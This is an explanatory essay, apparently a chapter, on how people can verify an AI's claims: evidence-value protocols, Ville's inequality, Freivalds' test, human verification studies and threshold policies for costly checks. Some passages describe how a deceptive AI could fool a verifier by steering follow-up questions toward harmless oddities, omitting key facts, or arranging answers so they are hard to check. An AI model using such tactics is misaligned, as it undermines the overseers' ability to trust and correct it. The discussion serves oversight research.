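1. The AI hands over the schedule, and the organiser writes out the 100 requirements. From now on, neither the schedule nor the original records may change. The organiser also picks δ, the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and sets the evidence value to 1.
2. The organiser draws one of the 100 requirements at random and asks the AI for the records and times that bear on it.
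3. The AI answers. The organiser compares the cited records with the originals, and the times with each other. The check passes only if the records match and the requirement holds.
4. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the claim at once. If it passes, the organiser multiplies the evidence value by a factor slightly above 1.
5. If the value has reached 1/δ, which is 20 when δ is 5%, the organiser accepts the claim. Otherwise the organiser returns to step 2, or rejects the claim if the round budget has run out.

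The check in step 3 is an *evidence check*, meaning that a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI answers. If the schedule breaks one requirement, the random draw picks that requirement with probability 1/100, and the check then fails because the recorded times overlap. The AI's answers save the organiser from searching for the records, but they cannot change the schedule or influence the draw.

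Suppose the organiser never makes a mistake. A schedule with one conflict passes each check with probability 0.99, so each pass multiplies the evidence value by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The value reaches 20 after 299 passes, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. With a budget of 20 rounds, the value can't rise above about 1.22, so the organiser will reject every schedule, even one with no conflicts.

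### Allowing for mistakes

People misread times, and an honest AI sometimes cites the wrong record. Zhang and colleagues describe each round with three numbers:

- *q*, the false-pass bound, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the verifier carries out correctly.
- *c* is a lower limit on the chance that the verifier carries out the check correctly.
- *a* is a lower limit on the chance that an honest AI answers adequately, meaning truthfully and with everything the check requires.

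A false claim is sure to fail a round if the verifier carries out the check correctly and a correct check exposes the problem. The first happens with probability at least *c* and the second with probability at least 1 − *q*, so the claim fails with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). It therefore passes with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The verifier uses this bound in practice, and each pass multiplies the evidence value by 1/*q̄*. For the schedule, *q* is 0.99. If the organiser carries out 99% of checks correctly, *q̄* is 1 − 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.9901. A less careful organiser gets less evidence from each pass, and one who never checks correctly gets none, because *q̄* is then 1. The derivation does not count misreadings that happen to make a false claim fail, so the bound is exact when every mistake ends in a pass.

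An earlier version of the protocol, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025), made no such allowance. It assumed independent rounds and an "Effective Verifier". *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes this as a verifier who can confirm valid answers and identify errors before fatigue sets in. According to the same paper, over *T* rounds such a verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 1 − *p*^*T*, where *p* is the chance in each round that the verifier asks for more instead of accepting, and accepts a false claim with probability at most *q*^*T*.

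Under those formulas, asking more questions makes both kinds of error rarer, because an honest AI has to satisfy the verifier only once in *T* attempts. In the newer protocol, an honest AI has to pass every round, so each extra question also adds a chance that the verifier rejects a true claim.

### Why a false claim rarely reaches the threshold

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem is about soundness. If the claim is false, the probability that its evidence value ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, whatever strategy the AI uses.

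The proof is easiest to follow as a bet in which the gambler's money is the evidence value. The gambler starts with £1 and stakes it all on the first check passing. If it passes, each pound becomes 1/*q̄* pounds, and the gambler stakes the whole sum on the next check. Any failure leaves the gambler with nothing.

If the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most *q̄*. On average, a bet therefore multiplies the gambler's holding by at most *q̄* × 1/*q̄* = 1, so the bets cannot make money on average. Suppose the gambler goes home on reaching £20. The average final holding is still at most £1. Everyone who reaches £20 goes home with at least that much, so at most one gambler in 20 can reach it. This is Ville's inequality. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace it to a 1939 work by Ville, who called it the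 theorem of gamblers' ruin.

The rounds do not have to be independent, as long as *q̄* is a valid limit in each round given everything that happened in earlier ones. An AI can track which requirements the organiser has checked and change its answers accordingly, but this doesn't improve its odds, because the next draw is fresh. The theorem also doesn't assume that the AI is honest, and *a* appears nowhere in it.

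Ville's inequality holds over the whole exchange, so the verifier may look at the evidence after every round and decide whether to go on. Ordinary significance tests lose their guarantee when researchers do this, and someone who keeps collecting data until the result looks significant will often find an effect that isn't there. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Election auditors are also tempted to stop at a convenient moment, and the method in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) relies on the same inequality as they examine more ballots.

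### What careful checking costs a true claim

The second theorem is about completeness. Let *K* be the number of passed checks needed to raise the evidence value to 1/δ. If the round budget is at least *K*, the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least the product of *a* × *c* over those *K* rounds. This is because a true claim passes any round in which the AI answers adequately and the verifier checks correctly. Both happen with probability at least *a* × *c* in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and *K* such rounds in a row lead to acceptance.

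The table applies both theorems to the schedule with 100 requirements, assuming δ = 5% and an AI that always answers adequately (*a* = 1).

| Chance that the organiser checks correctly (*c*) | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 299 | 97% |
| 0.999 | 299 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 302 | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 332 | less than one in a quadrillion |

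An organiser who makes one mistake in a hundred needs only three more checks than a perfect one. But a good schedule is now accepted only if the organiser makes no mistakes in 302 checks, and the guaranteed chance of that is 0.99^302, or about 0.048. This is slightly below the limit on the chance of accepting a bad schedule. Cho and Sun (2026) point out in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* that users care most about how often the outputs they receive are wrong. If half of all schedules have a conflict, half of the accepted ones could still have one under these two guarantees.

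Measured error rates suggest that 99% is a plausible figure for this kind of work. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from studies published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed data into a database, 0.29% of the fields were wrong. When people extracted data from medical records, which takes more searching and judgement, 6.57% were wrong. If the organiser's checks failed at the first rate, a true schedule would be guaranteed a 42% chance of acceptance. At the second rate, the guaranteed chance would be less than one in a billion. These rates are per field, and a single check of the schedule involves several fields.

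### The exchange rate between speed and trust

If *q*, *c* and *a* stay the same in every round, the number of passed checks needed is

*n* = log(1/δ) / log(1/*q̄*), rounded up,

and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is (*a* × *c*)^*n*. At *c* = 0.99, halving δ adds about 70 checks to the schedule review. Those 70 checks also halve the guaranteed chance of accepting a true schedule. The organiser pays for extra protection against bad schedules in both time and good schedules.

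The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim depends on a ratio, *r*, which is the chance that a round goes wrong for a true claim divided by the chance that a round exposes a false one. When both chances are small, the guarantee is about δ^*r*. At *c* = 0.99, the organiser makes mistakes about as often as the random draw finds the conflict, so *r* is about 1 and the guarantee is about 5%. At *c* = 0.999, *r* is about 0.1 and the guarantee is 74%. To accept at least 80% of true schedules, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake in 1,340 checks.

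The test with the two-coloured sheet of paper tolerates a far higher error rate from the verifier. A prover who cannot see two colours fails each round with probability 1/2, so the verifier needs only five rounds at the same δ of 5%. A verifier who compares the answer with the coin correctly 99% of the time accepts a true claim with probability at least 95%. With an average of one mistake every 23 rounds, that probability is still at least 80%.

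Random checks are a poor way to review this schedule. Zhang and colleagues note that a perfect organiser could settle the claim by checking each of the 100 requirements once, which takes about a third as many checks. The complete review is also better at *c* = 0.99. The organiser would accept a schedule with a single conflict only by misreading that requirement, which happens at most 1% of the time, and would accept a schedule with no conflicts with probability at least 0.99^100, or about 37%.

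Random checks save work when a false claim would fail many of them. A schedule that broke 14 of the 100 requirements would pass 20 perfect random checks less than 5% of the time, and one that broke half would pass five about 3% of the time. A single conflict is hard to find because each random check has a 99% chance of missing it. The interactive proofs of complexity theory avoid this problem by asking questions that a false claim is likely to fail wherever the error lies.

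### Should one failure be final?

Many true schedules fail because a single mistake reduces the evidence value to zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it, since the value then stays at zero however strong the later evidence is. The alternative is to stake only part of the money on each check.

If *c* is 0.999, the organiser could multiply the evidence value by 1.009 after a pass and by 0.1 after a failure. A false schedule's evidence value still doesn't grow on average, so the limit on false acceptance still holds. Reaching 20 now takes 335 passes without a failure, and each failure adds about 257 to that number. A true schedule needs roughly 450 checks on average, against 299 under the stricter rule, but with no limit on rounds it is certain to reach the threshold eventually. This doesn't work at *c* = 0.99, because a false schedule may then pass up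 to 99.01% of its checks and a true one as few as 99%. Counting passes and failures therefore cannot reliably separate them.

Looking again takes much less work. Suppose the organiser repeats the comparison whenever a check appears to fail, and records a failure only if it fails again. If each look is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other, a true schedule fails a round with probability at most 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The organiser will overlook a real conflict slightly more often, which raises the number of checks needed from 302 to 305. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true schedule rises from 4.8% to 97%, and the organiser should expect to need only about three second looks. The second theorem doesn't reflect this gain because it uses the same *c* for mistakes that pass a bad schedule and those that fail a good one.

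However, a second check helps only if it doesn't repeat the first mistake. An organiser who misunderstands how the records show time zones, for example, will misread the same entry twice. In the clinical studies, having two people enter the data separately and a third resolve any differences gave a pooled error rate of 0.14%, about half the rate for one person. If the two people's mistakes had been independent, the rate should have been far lower, though the comparison is rough because the two rates come from different sets of studies.

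### The range of review lengths that work

A verifier usually wants to limit both false acceptance and false rejection. Let γ be the largest acceptable chance of rejecting a true claim. The limit on false acceptance sets a minimum number of checks, and γ sets a maximum. Zhang and colleagues call the numbers of checks that satisfy both limits and fit within the round budget the *effective region*.

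In the paper's example, a verifier can manage 14 rounds. The verifier's chance of checking correctly is 98.5% in the first round and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further round. The AI always answers adequately, and a false claim passes a correct check at most 20% of the time. The verifier wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones.

One check is too few, since a false claim could pass it 21% of the time. Two checks reduce that to 4.5% and still accept at least 97% of true claims. With 11 checks, at most about one in 20 million false claims would be accepted, but only just over 80% of true claims are guaranteed to be accepted. With 12, that guarantee falls to 78%. The effective range is therefore 2 to 11 checks.

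Within that range, the verifier can choose how to trade one risk against the other. The protocol stops as soon as the evidence value reaches 1/δ, which here happens after two passed checks. A verifier who wants more certainty of catching false claims can fix a longer review in advance, up to 11 checks.

For the schedule at *c* = 0.99, with no second looks, the same γ of 20% allows at most 22 checks, while a δ of 5% requires at least 302. No length satisfies both, so giving the organiser more time would not help. Some review may still perform well in practice even when no length satisfies both bounds, because the bounds assume that every mistake would both pass a false claim and fail a true one. An organiser who sometimes overlooks clashes but never imagines them would accept every true schedule.

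### Following up without losing the guarantee

An organiser who picks every question at random makes no use of earlier answers. If an answer suggests that Lee's sessions are suspiciously close together, it makes sense to ask about Lee next. But a deceptive AI can exploit follow-up questions by drawing attention to harmless oddities, such as two back-to-back sessions, and away from the real conflict. If the AI's answers determine every question, a false schedule might pass every check.

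Zhang and colleagues solve this by mixing the two kinds of question, in what they call an anchored construction. Before each round, the organiser decides how likely the next question is to be random, then rolls a die to determine which kind to ask. With a ten-sided die, the organiser might draw a random requirement on a 1 or 2 and ask a follow-up otherwise. The AI sees the question but not how the organiser chose it, so it cannot treat the random questions differently.

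If the organiser asks a random question with probability λ, and a random question exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, then a false claim fails a correct check with probability at least λρ. The false-pass bound becomes

*q* = 1 − λρ,

even if the follow-ups catch nothing. In the schedule example, ρ is 1/100, so a λ of 0.2 gives a *q* of 0.998. This guarantee holds however skilfully the AI steers the other questions.

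The organiser needs more rounds when some of the questions are follow-ups. With perfect checking, the organiser needs 299 passes if every question is random, 598 if half are, and 1,497 if a fifth are. At *c* = 0.9, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the number rises from 332 if every question is random to 1,663 if a fifth are. In each case, the number of random questions needed stays about the same, and the follow-ups are added to it.

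The follow-ups may still be worth asking. A single failure is enough to reject the claim, and a good follow-up may find a conflict in the third round when random questions would have taken a hundred. This lowers the actual chance of accepting a bad schedule, but not the guaranteed limit on that chance. To count a passed follow-up as additional evidence, the organiser would have to show that the question has its own minimum chance of exposing a false claim.

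### Where the three numbers come from

The verifier can use the theorems to work out what follows from *q*, *c* and *a*, but has to justify those numbers separately for each task. For the schedule, *q* comes from the list of requirements, which works only if the list is complete. An organiser who forgets to include room clashes could accept a schedule with two sessions in the same room, however many checks it passes. The records also have to be right, since comparing an entry with a wrong booking can only confirm the wrong booking.

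Cho and Sun's method for deciding when an AI system may release its output also uses an evidence value based on Ville's inequality, but its evidence comes from an automatic evaluator's scores, which they calibrate on reference data. The method can handle tasks that don't break down into a list of requirements, but its guarantee depends on how closely the reference data resemble the cases the system handles in use. A bound from a random draw needs no such data and applies to each schedule separately.

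The value of *c* is harder to justify than *q*. It depends on the person's effort and expertise, and it must hold after every possible exchange with every possible AI. A dishonest AI could give accurate answers but arrange them so that the times are hard to compare. An organiser who was right in 99% of practice checks with a helpful AI has therefore not shown that *c* is 0.99 against a hostile one. If *c* is actually lower, the organiser gives each pass too much credit and accepts the claim too soon.

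An error in *a* does less harm. If the AI answers inadequately more often than the verifier expected, the verifier rejects more true claims, but the limit on accepting false ones still holds.

Both theorems also cover only one review of one fixed claim. After a rejection, the organiser will probably ask the AI for a corrected schedule, and each new schedule starts a new review. If the AI submits 14 bad schedules and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that the organiser accepts at least one is 51%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the organiser could divide it equally among the 14 reviews, but each review would then take 561 perfect checks instead of 299.

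Zhang and colleagues chose the values of *c* and *a* in their examples for illustration, and nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out the proposed checks that reliably.

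## Dividing a review into checks a person can carry out

A check that catches every false claim when carried out perfectly can still miss some when a person makes mistakes. If the person carries out the whole procedure correctly only 94% of the time, a false claim could pass 6% of the time. Five weaker checks that each miss a false claim half the time would all miss it only about 3% of the time, and a few mistakes would not raise that rate much. But the weaker checks need to be much easier to carry out, because a true claim has to pass all five.

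### Effort, load and expertise

Zhang and colleagues model *c*, the chance that a person carries out a check correctly, as

*c* = *f*(*e*, *ξ*) × exp(−*ℓ* / *r*(*ξ*)).

Here *e* is the effort the person spends on the check, *ξ* is their expertise and tools, and *ℓ* is the cognitive load, or how much material they must read and keep in mind. The factor *f* grows with effort and expertise, up to a ceiling just below 1 in the paper's examples. The exponential factor is 1 at zero load and shrinks as the load grows, though more slowly for an expert, because *r* increases with expertise. Zhang and colleagues call the model illustrative.

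Splitting a fixed amount of effort among more checks lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim, because the verifier has more chances to make a mistake and less effort for each check. In one example, the verifier has 20 units of effort and wants to accept at least 80% of true claims. Two checks with 10 units each guarantee a 93% chance of acceptance. Five checks with 10 units each would guarantee 83%, but 20 units allow only 4 per check, which lowers the guarantee to 76%. The longest review that meets the target has four checks. Nine times as much effort raises that limit only to ten.

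Smaller checks can make up for these drawbacks only if they reduce the total load. Under the model, a person is as likely to succeed at all five checks with a load of 0.04 each as at one check with a load of 0.20. Cutting a long proof into five parts and reading them all therefore doesn't make a true claim more likely to pass. The verifier needs a test that can expose an error without requiring them to read all the material.

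### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a test in 1977 for products of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of their product combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*. The top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The full product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Suppose an AI claims that the product is *C*, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier can test this without working out the product:

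1. Toss a coin for each column, and choose the columns that come up heads.
2. Add up the chosen columns of *C*.
3. Add up the chosen columns of *B*, and multiply *A* by the result.
4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3. If they differ, *C* is wrong.

| Chosen columns | Sum from *C* | *A* times the sum from *B* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| First only | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
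| Second only | (22, 51) | (22, 50) | fail |
| Both | (41, 94) | (41, 93) | fail |

A correct *C* always passes, while this wrong one passes half the time. No wrong answer can pass more often than that, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose we toss the coin for any one wrong entry's column last. Including that column changes the gap between the two results in the entry's row by the size of the error. The gap therefore cannot be zero both with and without the column, so at least one outcome of the last toss exposes the error.

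Multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices directly takes 15,600 additions and multiplications, while five tests take 11,700. The saving grows with matrix size. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, direct multiplication takes about 2 billion operations and five tests take about 30 million.

### Five tests against one direct multiplication

Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods on 20-by-20 matrices, giving each method 120 units of effort and the same calculating tool. They want to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, and call a review *certified* if its bounds guarantee both. Each of the five tests gets 24 units, and an honest AI answers adequately 99% of the time.

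| Method | Load per check | Limit on accepting a false claim | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 0.20 | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five Freivalds tests | 0.010 to 0.014 | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Direct multiplication, half the load | 0.10 | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

Five is the only number of tests that works. Four would only limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 6.5%, and six would guarantee only an 87% chance of accepting a true one.

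This result depends on the assumed loads. Direct multiplication would be certified if its load were halved, and it would then accept more true claims than the five tests do. The split of effort doesn't affect the comparison, because *f* reaches its ceiling of 0.995 at 24 units. Sharing the budget therefore doesn't weaken the five tests, and the direct check doesn't benefit from its other 96 units.

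Zhang and colleagues assign direct multiplication at least 14 times the load of a single test, although it involves less than seven times as much arithmetic. If load were proportional to arithmetic, each test would have a load of 0.03, the five tests would guarantee acceptance of only 89% of true claims, and neither method would be certified. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of operations doesn't measure mental load, but they have no better measure to support their own figures. The example shows that small checks can beat an exact one, but not that they do so for real people.

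### Judging one step of an argument

Every Freivalds test covers the whole matrix product, so five tests give five chances to catch any error. But when an argument is divided into steps, a person who checks one step can't catch an error in another. Each step needs a checker, and whoever gets the faulty step has to notice the fault.

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought tried this with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), using a method they called *factored evaluation*. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported it with several smaller claims, each backed by quotations from the review, and another expert added quotations that counted against the smaller claims. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The main claim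 passed only if every step did.

The researchers analysed 49 arguments with about four steps each. The best rule for combining the estimates accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. This strict rule accepted a claim only if nearly the lowest estimate for every step was above 23%, and the researchers chose it after seeing the estimates. A rule based on the middle estimate got 55% of the verdicts right, while rejecting every claim would have got 51% right.

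Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they tended to believe false claims as well as true ones. They often failed to notice missing evidence. Sometimes the step did not contain the evidence they needed. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations included the words "kids" and "brats" for the characters. Elsewhere, the review made clear that they were immature adults, but that evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. Hiding the rest of the review gave the judges less to read, but even a careful judge could then accept a false claim.

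The experiment was exploratory, and Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments. It still gives a reason to doubt that an argument can be divided without weakening the checks.

### Keeping the whole argument in view

Later studies have mostly shown people the whole argument, which doesn't necessarily help either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged a model's answers to competition-level mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With about 150 verdicts in each condition, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped.

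The layout of an argument seems to matter more. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 people look for errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. Those who read ordinary text succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 80.6% with a display that showed one step at a time and 85.6% with a diagram of how the steps were connected. The average time per problem also fell, from 65 seconds with ordinary text to about 60 with the step-by-step display and 58 with the diagram.

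Unlike Ought's judges, these participants could always see the original problem and move between steps. The displays also added colours and a summary, so the gain may not come from dividing up the solution. Because 450 of the 500 solutions in the study's collection contained an error, the results provide little evidence of how often people reject correct work.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions in six formats. GPT-5 wrote a separate solution to each problem for every format, so the solutions also differed in length and wording. Participants wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct solutions with plain step-by-step reasoning, compared with 20.8% when the solution was divided into smaller problems and 19.2% when it began with a plan. Neither format helped people find real errors. They identified the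 faulty step 95.5% of the time with plain reasoning, 90.5% with smaller problems and 57.1% with a plan.

Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the difference in false alarms depends on a few people's judgments. If the difference is real, it would matter in a review that rejects a claim after one failed check, because a single false alarm would be enough to reject a correct claim. Participants didn't notice the false alarms, and more of them chose the format with smaller problems than any other as the best for locating errors.

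None of these studies gave people a fixed amount of time and compared one large check with several small ones. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would do this. One group would review the whole claim at once, another would do small checks using evidence prepared in advance, and a third would do the same checks but ask the AI for the evidence. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the dialogue adds anything. Freivalds' test doesn't need a dialogue because the verifier can run it on a written answer.

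### Rationing careful checks over many answers

Someone who uses an AI all day may receive hundreds of answers and have time to examine only a few. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study how to choose those few. They assume that every answer gets a score from 0 to 1 from a quick check, such as another model's estimate of whether the answer is right. They also assume that a more thorough check, such as inspection by an expert, gives the correct verdict. The system can accept an answer based on its score, reject it, or send it for the more thorough check.

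This can go wrong in two ways, each with its own error rate:

- The *wrong-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without a costly check.
- The *wrong-rejection rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects without a costly check.

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as having to do 20 careful checks, and rejecting a right one is as bad as having to do five. Suppose also that the score is *calibrated*, meaning that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Accepting an answer with a score of 0.97 then does an expected harm equal to 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 checks, which is less than the one check needed to verify it. By the same calculation, the system should accept answers above 0.95, reject those below 0.20 and check the rest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that with a calibrated score, some policy with two thresholds like these is always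 optimal.

A calibrated score can still be useless. If 70% of answers are right and the quick check gives every answer a score of 0.7, the score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones. The system saves work only if many scores are close to 0 or 1.

### Adjusting the thresholds along the way

In practice, nobody knows how well calibrated the score is. The researchers therefore designed an algorithm that starts with two rough thresholds and corrects them as it goes:

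1. If the score is between the thresholds, run the costly check and follow its verdict.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, accept the answer, and if it is below the lower one, reject it. With a small probability, run the costly check instead, as a random audit.
3. Whenever a costly check finds a wrong answer, adjust the upper threshold. Raise it if the answer scored above it, and otherwise lower it slightly.
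4. Whenever a costly check finds a right answer, adjust the lower threshold. Lower it if the answer scored below it, and otherwise raise it slightly.

If the target for wrong acceptances is 5%, each upward step in the upper threshold is 19 times as large as a downward step, so the threshold tends to settle where about 5% of wrong answers score above it. An audit that had a one-in-ten chance of happening counts ten times as much as one that was certain to happen, to make up for the similar answers that the system didn't check.

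Without the audits, the system could accept wrong answers indefinitely without anyone noticing. If the easy check began to give almost everything a high score, hardly any of the more demanding checks would be left to reveal the problem.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin, whatever answers arrive and however inaccurate the weaker check is. With audits one time in ten and a typical step size of 0.05, their formula gives a margin of 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers, at 95% confidence. The margin falls to 3 points only after about 100,000 wrong answers. Error rates in the experiments were much closer to the targets. With both targets at 5%, the final error rates on mathematics problems were between 4.3% and 5.3%, though the researchers used different settings for each level of difficulty.

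### How much costly checking it saves

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, solved four-by-four Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. Another model scored each move, and the more demanding check was a program that compared the move with the solution.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 | none |
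| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 46% |
| 3% | 42.7% | 2.14 | 60% |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 77% |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 | 100% |

The method saved the least on the hardest mathematics problems, where the model made the most mistakes. It got 60% of them right with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, while checking every answer got 63.5% right with 2.8. The less intensive check was also less informative on these problems. It gave right answers an average score of 0.64 and wrong ones 0.26, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on easy problems.

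The guarantee also covers only the average over all answers. If a tenth of the wrong answers concern time zones, and the system accepts half of those but catches every other error, its wrong-acceptance rate is 5%. A user who asks mainly about time zones would get far less protection than that figure suggests. Soundness is a stronger guarantee because it limits the chance of accepting any given false claim.

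No people took part in these experiments. For the mathematics problems, GPT-4o did the more demanding check and was given the correct answer. A human expert would have no answer key and would sometimes make mistakes. If the expert missed one error in ten, the algorithm would count those wrong answers as right and adjust its thresholds to match, and the missed errors would not appear in its measured error rates.

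## Which questions a verifier's knowledge allows it to ask and check

A person can carry out every check on a list correctly and still accept a false claim, because nobody put the right question on the list. Suppose the conference schedule assigns a talk for 200 people to a room whose fire licence allows 80. The organiser could miss the problem for three different reasons:

- The organiser doesn't know that rooms have legal limits, so the question never comes up.
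- The organiser feels uneasy about the room but can't turn this into a precise question. They ask, "Is the room all right?" and the AI says yes, meaning only that nobody else has booked it.
- The organiser asks whether the licence allows 200 people, and the AI says it does, but the organiser has no access to the licence.

A verifier who doesn't know what to ask needs different help from one who can't check the answer. A colleague's checklist could prompt the question, but the verifier would still need a copy of the licence to check the answer. In the ten-question experiment, Haiku struggled to come up with useful questions, and it found more problems when Opus wrote them.

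### How answers change the available questions

Zhang and colleagues write C(*h*, *i*) for the set of all questions that a verifier can formulate, given the dialogue history *h* and the verifier's information state *i*. The information state is what the verifier brings to the exchange, such as knowledge, records and tools. The set includes weak and redundant questions. The verifier can question a premise only after the prover has stated it, and can request a computation only if it has a way to check the result.

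Each answer adds to the history, but the information state stays fixed throughout the review. Suppose the AI explains that it moved Lee's panel to the morning because the recording crew leaves at noon. The organiser, who hadn't thought about the crew, can now ask whether any afternoon session needs recording. But they can check the reply only if they already have a list of the sessions to be recorded.

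A deceptive AI can use the same effect to steer the organiser. If it talks at length about the recording crew, it gives the organiser many harmless questions to ask, and the organiser may use every round on them. If it never mentions how many people each session expects, the organiser may not think to compare that number with the size of the room.

Drawing questions at random from a list written in advance makes them harder to steer, but the questions will not cover a requirement the organiser left out, such as the fire licence. The limit on false acceptance therefore applies only to the claim that the schedule meets the listed requirements.

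### Five ways to check an answer

The organiser can ask the AI anything, but a reply counts as evidence only if the organiser has something to compare it with. The table lists five possibilities.

| What the verifier compares the answer with | Example | How a false claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| An answer the verifier already knows | The organiser asks when the keynote starts, having booked it personally. | The AI is right about the keynote and wrong about other sessions. |
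| Evidence that the answer points to | The AI names the page where the venue publishes its room limits. | The organiser cannot tell that the page describes a different building. |
| A fixed record | The organiser compares Lee's panel with Lee's booking. | Lee changed plans, and nobody updated the booking. |
| The AI's other answers | The organiser asks when one session ends and, later, when the next one in that room starts. | All the answers fit the same false story. |
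| Formal rules that a computer applies | A program checks a proof that no two sessions overlap. | The formal statement leaves out sessions that run past midnight. |

The organiser learns nothing new about the schedule by asking a question whose answer they already know, unless the question is designed like the coin test with the two-coloured sheet.

Comparing the AI's answers with each other takes the least knowledge, since it requires only a transcript, but it also establishes the least, because false answers can agree with each other. Juba and Sudan (2007) give an extreme example in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*. If one person uses "left" to mean right and "clockwise" to mean anticlockwise, and swaps every related word too, the conversation can make perfect sense to both people. Neither will notice the misunderstanding unless something outside the conversation reveals it.

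### A genie that can only point to evidence

In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a genie that answers questions only by directing people to ordinary evidence. The evidence must make the answer clear to any competent person who examines it, without requiring them to trust the genie. The name comes from NP, the class of problems with short, easily checked proofs. Aaronson limits each answer to 1,000 characters of plain English, which is enough to give a location or outline an argument.

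One of his questions is what happened to Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, and where to find the remains that would confirm it. Searching one spot is much easier than searching an entire ocean, and investigators can identify an aircraft from its wreckage no matter who told them where to look.

Another question is where to find the Ark of the Covenant, the chest that held the Ten Commandments according to the Hebrew Bible. Ernest Davis, commenting on the post, doubted that people could check the answer. They could follow the genie's directions and dig up an ancient chest, but they would still need to establish that it was the Ark.

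Some mathematical questions have the same weakness. The Collatz procedure halves a whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats this with the result. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Davis suggested asking for the smallest exception, but Aaronson replied that verifying one might take far too long. A number that hasn't reached 1 after a billion steps might still reach it later.

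People can also find evidence convincing when they shouldn't. Another commenter, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, pointed out that people may expect a plan for solving climate change to work when it wouldn't, so a hostile genie could choose one that merely sounds good. Stephens-Davidowitz suggested then asking whether any argument would convince people that the plan is a bad idea, but suspected that a hostile genie would still do more harm than good.

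Aaronson later added a rule that anyone proposing a question must explain how to verify the answer, if that isn't obvious. People who question an AI could adopt the same rule. The organiser would then look for a copy of the fire licence before asking the AI what the licence allows.

When the genie provides no evidence, people learn that no suitable evidence exists. They can't conclude this when an AI provides none, because the AI may have failed to find the evidence or may be hiding it, and they usually can't tell which.

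### What a machine-checked proof leaves for a person to check

As Aaronson notes, mathematics has the advantage that a mechanical procedure can check a full proof. For example, Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, has a small core program called the kernel that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The proof runs to hundreds of pages, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. If Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to read those pages to know that the theorem holds. A person still has to check that the formal statement, with its definitions and assumptions, means what they intended. Miranda considers this much less work than checking the proof, but warns that a valid proof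 of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, they argue that if a formal proof is too long for people to inspect, people have to trust the AI that wrote it. This overlooks the proof assistant's kernel, which checks a long proof as strictly as a short one, whoever wrote it. Their other objections are stronger. Many important tasks are hard to express formally, and a formal specification may be wrong.

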